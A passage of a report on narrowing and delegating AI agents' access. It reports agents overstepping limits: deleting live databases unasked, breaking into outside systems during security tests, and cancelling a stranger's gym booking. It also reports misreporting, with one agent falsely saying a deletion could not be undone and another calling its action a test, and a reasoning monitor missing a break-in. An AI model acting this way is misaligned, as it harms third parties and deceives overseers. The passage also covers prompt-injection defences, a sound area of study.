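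Under the theorem, a child agent can still have the same maximal blast radius as its parent, so an organisation could pass on full authority at every step. The system's default settings avoid this by lowering the allowance each time.

The theorem also compares holders along a single chain. If Alice's agent has 0.6 left and starts two sub-agents with 0.4 each, they could use 0.8 between them, more than their parent had. To prevent this, the gateway has to count what both sub-agents use against the same allowance.

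Containment also does not stop a sub-agent from misusing the access it has. In another test from *Bounded Agents*, 60.4% of 510 attacks aimed at direct harm succeeded despite the checks, because each needed only one action the agent was allowed to take. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in the same test, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair of actions was removed from the list of forbidden pairs.

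### Sub-agents with their own credentials

Suppose another team built the invoice sub-agent for the whole company and gave it a service account that can read all 1,000 employee files. Alice's agent sends the sub-agent a token for three invoices. The sub-agent can read three files if it uses this token through the gateway, but it can also contact the file server directly with its own key and read any of the 1,000.

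The gateway's records still show a limit of three files because the direct request never reaches the gateway. The theorem is still true, but this system doesn't meet its conditions. A map of permissions would need an extra arrow from the sub-agent's key to the file server, just as it would need one for a forgotten password.

Alice's agent has access to only 20 files, but through delegation it can now ask the sub-agent to fetch any of the other 980. If Alice's email contains a hidden instruction, her agent may pass it to the sub-agent, which has far more access than Alice does. The sub-agent is then the confused deputy, and checking only the permissions of Alice's agent won't reveal the danger.

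Sub-agents commonly have their own identities and credentials. Zhou and Zhang describe delegated agents this way, and Surapani and colleagues list independent credentials among the things sub-agents may bring with them. Giving each sub-agent its own identity is also good practice, because the "act" field would otherwise contain nothing useful.

The danger arises when the credential that proves the sub-agent's identity also grants access to files. The firm could give the sub-agent a certificate that identifies it but carries no file permissions, and have the file server also require a token from Alice. Zhou and Zhang also describe systems in which an intermediary keeps the keys and uses them for the agent, so the agent never holds a key it could use elsewhere.

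### What the standards cover

Existing standards can handle a single step of delegation fairly well. Alice's agent can exchange her token for one that works at a single service, covers fewer operations and expires quickly. Her original token can include a "may_act" field that lists who may act for her. South considers current OAuth methods adequate for agents that work within one organisation while the user is present.

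A single token request can list several services and several operations. Jones and colleagues explain that such a request effectively covers every listed operation at every listed service. For example, an agent that needs to read files and delete emails might request one token with "read" and "delete" permissions for both the file and email services. That token would also let it delete files. Requesting a separate token for each service would be safer.

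When delegation takes several steps, the token can record who took part. If Alice's agent passes work to a sub-agent, the authorisation server can put the sub-agent in the "act" field and nest the agent inside it as an earlier actor. An auditor can then follow the chain back to Alice. But Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors are "informational only", and that a service must base its decision on the main fields and the current actor. A file server that follows this rule can't refuse a request merely because an untrusted agent took part earlier.

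The record of earlier actors may also be less reliable than it looks. A server that issues a new token can copy their names from the old one, and McGuinness warns that the server may not have authenticated them independently. McGuinness's draft proposes a consistent way to name actors and label them as AI agents, services or other types, but it leaves each organisation to decide which agents may act for which people.

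Recording a delegation chain doesn't reduce the authority passed along it. *Bounded Agents* notes that token exchange has no built-in calculation that reduces authority at every step, and no rule against dangerous combinations of permitted actions. An authorisation server can issue narrower tokens, but someone has to configure it to.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, even if the agent's circumstances change. They propose storing each delegation in the authorisation system and checking its conditions whenever an agent makes a request. For instance, Alice could let an agent read her email only while it runs inside the company's network. If the agent moved elsewhere, its next request would fail.

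Some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent add restrictions to a token without contacting the server that issued it. For example, the agent can give a sub-agent a version that covers only three invoices, and cryptography prevents the sub-agent from removing that limit. This suits long chains of delegation and agents in different organisations, where contacting a central server at each step would be slow or impractical.

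However, these tokens are hard to cancel. If Alice withdraws her agent's access, sub-agents that the server doesn't know about may already hold restricted copies. In ordinary token exchange, cancelling the old token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one either, because the exchange creates no lasting link between them. Cancelling access is even harder when Alice and Bob share a sub-agent, since it may need to lose Alice's authority but keep Bob's.

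The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations record each chain of delegation, and either prohibit unapproved delegations or give them an expiry time. Expiry alone may be too slow, because a sub-agent making ten requests a second could make 600 before a one-minute token expired. South therefore suggests also limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential. A token that stopped working after three reads would be enough for Alice's invoices.

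## What happens when an agent with wide access misbehaves or is taken over?

An agent that goes wrong can do more damage than a person with the same access, because it can repeat an action thousands of times before anyone notices, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Speed makes little difference when a single action does all the harm, as when an agent deletes a database. Attackers can also misuse an agent's access without involving its model, as in August 2025, when thieves used tokens belonging to an AI product to copy data from many companies.

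### Speed, detection and reversal

The damage an identity does before someone stops it depends roughly on three things:

damage = actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it × share of actions that nobody can undo

Suppose a clerk misreads a new policy and makes one wrong refund every two minutes. Her manager notices after four hours, when she has made 120. An agent that misreads the same policy makes five wrong refunds a second, and has made 3,000 by the time the firm stops it after ten minutes. That is 25 times as many, because the agent worked 600 times faster and the firm stopped it only 24 times sooner. If the firm can recover nine refunds out of ten, it loses 12 refunds to the clerk's mistake and 300 to the agent's. To keep the agent to 120 wrong refunds, the firm would have to stop it within 24 seconds.

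Speed can also make a mistake easier to notice. An alarm that sounds after 100 unusual refunds would sound after 20 seconds for the agent and 200 minutes for the clerk. But if someone then takes two minutes to respond, the clerk makes one more refund and the agent makes another 600, so most of the agent's damage happens after the alarm sounds.

The formula no longer applies once there is nothing left to damage. If the firm has only 500 refundable orders, the agent can refund them all in 100 seconds, so the damage is the same whether the firm notices after ten minutes or a day. The clerk would need nearly 17 hours. A fast agent can therefore do all the damage its access allows before anyone reacts, while a person usually does much less.

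An agent's speed matters mainly for harm that builds up, such as wrong payments, copied records or unwanted messages. A single command that deletes the customer database does the same damage whether a clerk or an agent runs it. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, access to his messaging account. It sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and wrote to random contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026).

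### Copies that share a fault

A firm with 100 clerks can expect their mistakes to be spread out. Suppose each clerk has a 1% chance of misapplying the refund policy on any day, independently of the others. On average, one clerk misapplies it each day, and five or more do so on only about one day in 300.

Now suppose the firm runs 100 copies of one agent, and on 1% of days a badly worded notice arrives that all of them misread. The average is still one failure a day, but all 100 copies fail on the same days and none fail on the rest. A firm that can easily absorb one clerk's wrong refunds each day may not be able to absorb those of 100 agents in an afternoon.

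Real agents fall between these extremes, because chance affects what each copy does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network in a security exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, about 21 of 100 copies would do the same. They wouldn't need to communicate, because they would all have the same model and task.

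People can share a fault too, for instance if a manager sends all 100 clerks the wrong policy. Shared faults are easier to repair in software, because correcting the agent's instructions once corrects every copy, whereas the manager has to make sure all 100 clerks read the new policy.

### Valid credentials and slow detection

Misuse is hard to notice when the agent had permission for everything it did. In April 2026, a customer's agent asked Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, to delete a live database. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any command from a person or a routine script, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident.

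Even a company that keeps full records of its agents can take months to find a problem. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test, and Anthropic found the record only in August. It later checked whether several kinds of monitor would have caught its models' break-ins. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious break-in, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

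Once an organisation notices the problem, it can usually stop an agent quickly. An administrator can cancel a token or shut down every copy of the agent without tracking down an employee or worrying about accusing the wrong person. However, the administrator has to know about every credential the agent can use. If other programs share the agent's key, cancelling it will stop them too.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft

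Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support requests. Drift held tokens that let it into these customers' Salesforce accounts without anyone logging in.

Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole Drift's tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. They copied large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

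A sales manager at one of these companies might have been able to read everything that Drift could read there, but would not normally have had access to the records of hundreds of other companies. A Google analyst explained in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* that the thieves used a program to automate the theft at each organisation. If they reached all 700 organisations in those 11 days, they averaged about 64 a day.

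The attackers then searched the copied records for passwords and keys to other services, which Larsen and colleagues believe was their main aim. A password in an old support request could therefore give someone with a Drift token access to a different system, as the forgotten settings file did for the reporting program described earlier.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, which cut off the thieves' access for all customers at once but could not recover the data already stolen. Customers learned only gradually how serious the theft was. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the stolen tokens, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2025). Salesloft also indicated at first that the theft affected only customers who used the Salesforce connection. On 28 August, Google confirmed that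 the thieves had also used Drift tokens to get into a very small number of Google email accounts. They could open only the accounts that customers had connected to Drift, not others at the same companies.

Drift's language model made no decisions in this theft, and tokens from an ordinary calendar application would have been just as useful to a thief if they had given access to the same records. The case is strong evidence that giving software standing access can be dangerous, but it isn't evidence that agents are unpredictable.

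### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database, which contained records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was in a "freeze" at the time, so nothing was supposed to change.

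Lemkin owned the project, so the agent was acting with roughly the same access he had. An employee in a similar role might have had less, because many firms keep developers' test systems separate from live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted live data and that this "should never be possible", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the database.

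Nothing stopped the deletion, and Lemkin found out afterwards. Vanlightly recounts that the agent told Lemkin he couldn't reverse it, but he tried anyway and got his data back. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered databases. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data permanently.

The request that Railway received in April 2026 came from Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. The agent was working on a test system when it deleted the live database, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry. Crane, PocketOS's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request removed both the database and the backups stored with it.

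Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It found a Railway token on the user's computer and decided that deletion would help fix an unrelated problem. Railway offers tokens that cover a single project, but this one covered everything in the account. Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway's design made it easy to create a token with more access than the work required.

The agent had no more permission than the account's owner, and a person with the same token could have sent the same request. But someone who deleted the database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, whereas the agent sent its request directly through software, where deletions took effect immediately.

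Railway later recovered all the data, so the lasting loss was the disruption to PocketOS and its customers. Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

Abdelwahab argues that agents need extra safeguards because they often don't understand the difference between test and live systems, and tend to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. However, another Railway customer had made a similar mistake 11 days earlier. In the forum post *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, the customer describes trying to fix a conflict between two storage volumes and deleting the wrong one, which held live data. The customer used the same type of direct request as the PocketOS agent. A Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

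These two cases suggest that an immediate, irreversible delete command is dangerous whoever uses it. One difference between them supports Abdelwahab's argument. The customer was trying to repair the live database and chose the wrong volume, while the agent had a task on a test system and no reason to touch live data.

### An outage with two explanations

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a problem with Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times later reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper's information came from four unnamed people, one of whom said that engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention". The agent reportedly chose to delete the system and rebuild it (The Decoder, *AWS AI coding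 tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*).

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It blamed a misconfigured role and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said that the problem affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts.

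Both explanations could be right, because the role allowed the agent to delete the system but doesn't explain why the agent chose to. An engineer with the same role could have caused the same interruption, but might have looked for a smaller repair first. Amazon's statement doesn't address the reported decision to delete and rebuild, so the evidence for the agent's part in the incident comes from anonymous sources.

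Amazon has since made a second person's review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder notes that this review had not been mandatory for the AI tools, which reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator.

Two months before the Kiro incident, a much more serious AWS outage disrupted services such as Snapchat and Venmo for 15 hours. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Older kinds of automation can therefore do far more damage than an agent if more services depend on them.

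### Test agents that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to attack a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected.

The models had no permissions on the systems they attacked, so an ordinary access review would have found nothing. They reached other organisations' systems through the open connection and weaknesses in those systems. A human security tester with the same connection could have reached the same systems, but would normally have had an agreed list of targets. The models' instructions didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack.

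Different models went wrong in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted records. Four separate runs attacked the same company, which is another example of copies sharing a fault.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from points in the same record.
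- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic reran parts of the tests with altered evidence to find out how much the models' beliefs mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

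Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that they had been reckless. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet.

The UK institute's tests suggest that a misconfigured connection isn't the whole explanation. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still went beyond the exercise in about a fifth of runs. But in both sets of tests, the models were told to carry out an attack and ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general products, so the results don't show how often an agent would do this in routine work such as sorting invoices.

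Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases from other tests and from the company's everyday use of Claude, in which models submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions on data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. It has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

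### A place in a gym class

An agent can also cause harm with only an ordinary customer's access. In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a man named Andrew who was using OpenClaw, running on a Claude model, to book gym classes. The agent found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It removed the person in first place and then told Andrew that this had been a test (Schneier, *AI Genie in the Wild*, 2026).

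The booking system didn't properly check whether customers were entitled to cancel a reservation, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Any customer who knew how to send the right request could have cancelled someone else's booking. Most wouldn't have known how, and many who did wouldn't have tried it on a stranger. The agent had the same access as a customer, but it had the technical knowledge to use more of it.

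The incident involved a single action, and Andrew found out quickly because the agent told him. He asked it to put the other person back, but it couldn't, as Dellinger notes in *An AI Hacked Into a Gym to Secure a Spot* (2026).

The day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called the case an example of specification gaming, because the agent had done what Andrew wanted in a way he hadn't approved. Only one stranger lost a place on a waiting list, but the same flaw could do more harm if many customers used agents. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) warns that billions of agents could multiply the effects of every loophole they learn to exploit.

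### What the different causes show

The incidents support different claims about agents, depending on what caused them.

| Incident | Began with stolen credentials? | Agent's own choice? | Weakness in access or safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Yes | No | Standing access to many customers' data |
| Replit | No | Yes | Development agent could delete live data |
| PocketOS | No | Yes | Token covered the whole account, and deletion was immediate |
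| Kiro | No | Reported, but Amazon blames user error | Role had broader permissions than expected |
| Anthropic's four security tests | No | Yes | Test environment left connected to the internet |
| UK institute's tests | No | Yes | Internet access deliberately enabled |
| Gym booking | No | Yes | Inadequate checks on cancellations |

Only the Salesloft case clearly involved more access than a person in a similar role would have. In the Replit, PocketOS and gym cases, the agent had roughly the same access as the person it worked for, and in the Kiro case it reportedly had an engineer's role. These other cases are evidence that agents can use access in unexpected ways, but not that agents have more access than people do.

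Most of the cases also involved a weakness that someone could have fixed beforehand, which fits Cosgrove's argument that agents inherit existing risks. But an agent that tries many ways to complete a task is more likely than a script to use a weakness that has been harmless for years.

### Which incidents become known

Published incidents are not a representative sample. The PocketOS deletion attracted international attention, while the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume 11 days earlier got a short reply on a support forum. The press rarely reports it when a person deletes a database, so comparing press reports would make agents look more dangerous than people even if both made this mistake equally often.

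Many agents' mistakes also go unnoticed. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another Railway user, johanstivenrengifo, reports that an agent asked to analyse a connection error deleted the database and replaced it with an empty one. The post received no replies. Other cases become public only because the person involved chooses to talk about them. Dellinger points out that Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and that stories about how dangerous AI is can also advertise how capable it is.

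First reports can overstate or understate the damage. Lemkin and Crane believed at first that they had lost their data, but both got it back. Salesloft's first notice made the theft look much less serious than it was.

Incidents are also difficult to turn into a rate, because hardly anyone publishes how many times agents did similar work without a problem. Anthropic is an exception. It found its first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 records of security tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. That is about one run in 23,500, although the search missed some records, including those of the fourth incident. In the UK institute's tests, the rate was about one in five. The two figures cover different models and tasks and count different kinds of behaviour, so neither is a general failure rate for agents.

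## How far can an agent's access be narrowed while it stays useful?

An organisation can remove most of an agent's access and still keep it useful if the agent does one kind of work, such as answering customers' emails. In one common test, rules that checked every action cut the share of attacks that succeeded from about 40% to 1%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Access is harder to narrow for open-ended work, because nobody knows beforehand what the agent will need. Asking a person to approve extra access helps less than it seems to. No method yet deals well with actions that are harmless one at a time but harmful together.

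### Permissions come before the plan

Noyan points out in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent typically gets every tool its role might need, before it has a task, and keeps them all whatever it is doing.

Phone apps ask for permission in two ways, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, explain why neither suits agents. Asking at installation works for an app because its developer already knows what data it will use, but an agent's needs aren't known that early. An app can also ask when it first needs something, such as the phone's location, because it needs only a few things. An agent would have to ask too often, since one request may need many pieces of data.

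*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. The agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read the list. If the list includes summarizing recent emails, the agent needs permission to read them. But one of those emails may contain a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Legitimate and malicious reasons for more access both reach the agent as text in an email.

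Permissions are easy to list when developers fix the steps in advance, but a fixed workflow can't handle a request they didn't foresee. One developer in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how people who build agents handle the risks, had replaced a flexible agent with a "predefined workflow". According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), the dilemma for developers who keep a flexible agent is that a useful agent needs authority that can change during the task.

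### Five levels at which to narrow access

Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails. Its account can read all 50,000 orders, issue refunds and write to anyone. Maria, who has placed three orders, writes to ask when her table will arrive. The shop could narrow the agent's access at five levels while the agent deals with her email.

| Level | Rule for Maria's email | What the agent can no longer do |
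|---|---|---|
| Tools shown | The agent sees the tools for looking up orders and replying, but not the refund tool | Refund her if she asks for that too |
| Each call | Software outside the model checks every call and allows one reply | Send a correction |
| Arguments | The agent may look up only her orders and reply only to the address on her account | Copy in her husband |
| Data returned | The lookup gives the delivery date, but not her home address or card details | Confirm where the table is going |
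| Authority passed on | A sub-agent that translates her email gets the text and no tools | Have the sub-agent check a product's name in the catalogue |

Suppose a thief writes the email, pretending to be Maria, and hides an instruction in it to send him every order. The limits on arguments help because the agent can open only three orders instead of 50,000, and its reply goes to Maria. Hiding the refund tool doesn't help, because the theft requires only the lookup and reply tools, which the agent also needs for its normal work.

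Many agents are restricted only by which tools they are given. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common software frameworks for building agents, found that the frameworks let developers choose an agent's tools but don't check by default whether each call is authorised. In *The Perils of Agency*, nine of 35 participants described controlling both the data their agents could access and the tools the agents could use.

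An agent can also leak personal data through a legitimate call, for example by pasting Maria's whole email into a delivery company's search form. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that removes personal details a tool doesn't need before the call goes out. Its test covered 90 scenarios but simulated four language models by altering scripted calls in fixed ways, so it can't show how much unnecessary data real models share.

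When an agent passes authority to a sub-agent, the main danger is that a manipulated agent will request too much for the sub-agent. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) addresses this in coding agents by setting a limit on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool results. Text in a file can't raise the limit, and sub-agents' authority must stay within it. The limit depends on predicting what the task will need, so the agent can get stuck if the limit is too low.

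### Rules that change during the task

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, checks each tool call and its arguments against a list of rules, such as "allow messages to this person", and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program then compares the old and new rules using logic, without a language model. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but changes that add any need approval first.

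In the to-do list example, the first rules allow only a search for the colleague's email. Once the agent has read the list, Progent proposes adding three tools, which requires approval. These tools read emails, look up the user's name on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and send Slack messages. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, Progent limits messages to that name, which requires no approval. If the hidden instruction then tricks the model into proposing a rule that allows sending email, the comparison marks the rule as an addition, and the approver can refuse it.

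Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another test, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, the agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

In the main tests, all additions to the rules were approved automatically, so these results don't depend on a careful approver. Refusing every addition was safer but could block tools that a task needed. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every addition, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes to the rules were additions, so the reviewer had fairly few decisions to make.

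Progent succeeds partly because its rules can restrict a tool's arguments. An older defence has a model choose the tools for a task and hides the rest. It blocked fewer attacks than Progent and let the agent complete fewer tasks, because it could only allow a tool completely or not at all. With that defence, the furniture shop would have to choose between an agent that can email anyone and one that can't reply.

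Even a 1% success rate may be too high for an agent that reads strangers' emails all day. If each malicious email had an independent 1% chance of working, someone who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. AgentDojo's attacks don't quite fit that assumption, since some may always fail, but a real attacker can keep changing the wording.

The main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models resist these attacks better. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the hidden instructions 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. In a larger test cited by *Bounded Agents*, attackers made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Better models therefore reduce the need for outside checks but don't remove it.

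### Permissions worked out from a plan

A system can also have the agent produce a plan, then work out the fewest permissions that cover it. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this with the permissions that services already offer. It was tested on ten real applications, such as Gmail and Dropbox. Each permission covers a group of operations, and MiniScope treats permissions that cover more operations as more sensitive.

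In a simplified version, let c(g) be the number of operations that permission g covers. The system chooses the set of permissions G that makes

Σ c(g), summed over every g in G,

as small as possible, while making sure that at least one permission in G covers each step of the plan. Suppose a plan involves reading and sending email. One permission covers five reading operations, another covers two sending operations, and a third covers all 30 operations. The first two permissions together cost 7 and the third costs 30, so the system asks the user for the first two.

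MiniScope uses ordinary optimisation software, which can't follow hidden instructions, to find the smallest set of permissions the agent needs. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. MiniScope made the agent only 1% to 7% slower. Zhu and colleagues also found that six existing connections between assistants and applications had more access than they needed.

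MiniScope's evaluation measured permissions, delay and users' effort, but not how many attacks succeeded. MiniScope can't stop misuse of a permission the user has granted. A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions, as *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found for many tasks on Microsoft's service. In that case, the set MiniScope chooses depends on how it scores sensitivity.

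Surapani and colleagues also describe PAuth, another design that derives permissions from the task.

### Filtering tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) changes the tools available to an agent at every step. Before deployment, the software checks which tools the agent actually has and labels each one low-risk or high-risk. By default, read-only tools are low-risk and tools that change something are high-risk.

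The rule for each step depends on what the agent proposes:

- If it proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps all its low-risk tools.
- If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just those tools, and a second model judges each call.
- If it proposes both kinds, it keeps the low-risk tools and the high-risk calls wait for a later step.

The furniture shop's agent could therefore look things up freely, but each reply or refund would need a separate decision. The judging model receives only a short summary of the task's progress, not the agent's reasoning, so a manipulated agent has a harder time persuading it. However, another model writes that summary partly from what the tools returned, so a hidden instruction might still end up in the summary.

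On AgentDojo, this method had the lowest attack success rate of those compared, and the agent completed more tasks with it than without protection. Betser and colleagues say that Progent clearly reduces the number of tasks completed, while Shi and colleagues report that it doesn't. Betser and colleagues took the results for competing methods from the original papers instead of rerunning the tests, so differences in the models or test settings could explain the disagreement. They also report that CaMeL, which divides the work between separate models, stopped most attacks but completed far fewer tasks.

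The default labels would suit some organisations poorly. Reading is low-risk if the concern is that an agent might change something, but a hospital or law firm may worry more about what the agent reads. Betser and colleagues let each organisation choose its own labels, so the organisation has to choose them well.

### Short-lived access, sandboxes and limits

All these methods control what an agent does during a task. Just-in-time access also limits how long each permission lasts, by granting it when the agent needs it and removing it afterwards. Suppose the shop's agent issues 30 refunds a day. A permanent key works 24 hours a day. If the shop instead issues a two-minute token for each refund, the agent can issue refunds for at most one hour a day, and a thief who copies a token has at most two minutes to use it.

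Short token lifetimes offer less protection against prompt injection, because a manipulated agent can request a token as usual and will get it unless the issuing system checks the reason for the request. Limiting the token to one customer and one amount would help more.

An agent can keep access it no longer needs even when every call is checked. *CreepScope* (2026) treats checking calls and removing unneeded access as different properties. After answering Maria, for instance, the shop's agent may still be able to open her orders while it works on another customer's email. Each later lookup would pass a check that tests only whether the agent has permission.

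Standards for short-lived, narrow tokens exist, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on identity for agents, says that just-in-time access is still not common everywhere. Long-lived keys remain popular because they are often the fastest way to get an agent working.

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. It works even if nobody predicted what the agent would do, so it can also protect against a forgotten password, as long as either the file containing the password or the system it unlocks is outside the sandbox. NIST suggests sandboxes for agents that run on an employee's own computer, where they might otherwise have all of the employee's access. But the shop's agent still needs to read emails and send replies, and an attack can come through those channels.

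*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests a strict sandbox built on seL4, a small operating-system core designed to keep programs apart. The agent can call only the functions that its task in the AgentDojo test requires. The researchers took each list of functions from the test's model answers, reasoning that someone carefully writing the permissions would grant the same ones. Companies rarely have model answers for the tasks an agent will face, such as handling new emails.

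Limits on spending and speed are cruder but easier to set. If the shop normally refunds £600 a day and up to £1,500 on its busiest days, it could set a daily limit of £1,500. On a normal day, an attacker could then take £900 on top of the £600 in legitimate refunds. A limit of £700 would reduce that to £100 but would delay legitimate refunds on busy days. Neither limit would prevent a leak of customers' data.

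### Asking a person

When an agent unexpectedly needs more access, the simplest way to handle it is to ask a person. If the shop's agent handles 1,000 emails a day with four tool calls each, a person who approves every call has to make 4,000 decisions a day. At five seconds each, that takes more than five and a half hours. Approving only the 30 refunds would take two and a half minutes.

People who get too many requests may start approving them without reading, a problem known as consent fatigue. NIST compares it to an attack in which someone floods an employee's phone with login requests until the employee accepts one. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked depended partly on time pressure and their trust in the agent. Salerno and colleagues warn developers not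 to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only show that the user is tired of being asked.

Commercial agents don't yet offer a good middle way between frequently asking users for permission and leaving decisions to an automatic reviewer that users can't see into and have little control over. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that users often had to choose between the two in the five agents it examined in May and June 2026, which included versions of Claude and ChatGPT. It also reviewed 21 systems, mostly from research papers, and found that none fully combined low effort for users with precise rules that are enforced the same way every time.

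Software could also learn what a user tends to allow. Wu and colleagues collected decisions about sharing data from 205 people and built a model that predicted them with 85.1% accuracy. Such a model would spare users many permission requests, but about one in seven of its predictions would be wrong.

People could also write their own rules for an agent in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

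One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had already reviewed the actions, allowing eight and referring ten to the person. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote own rules |
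|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

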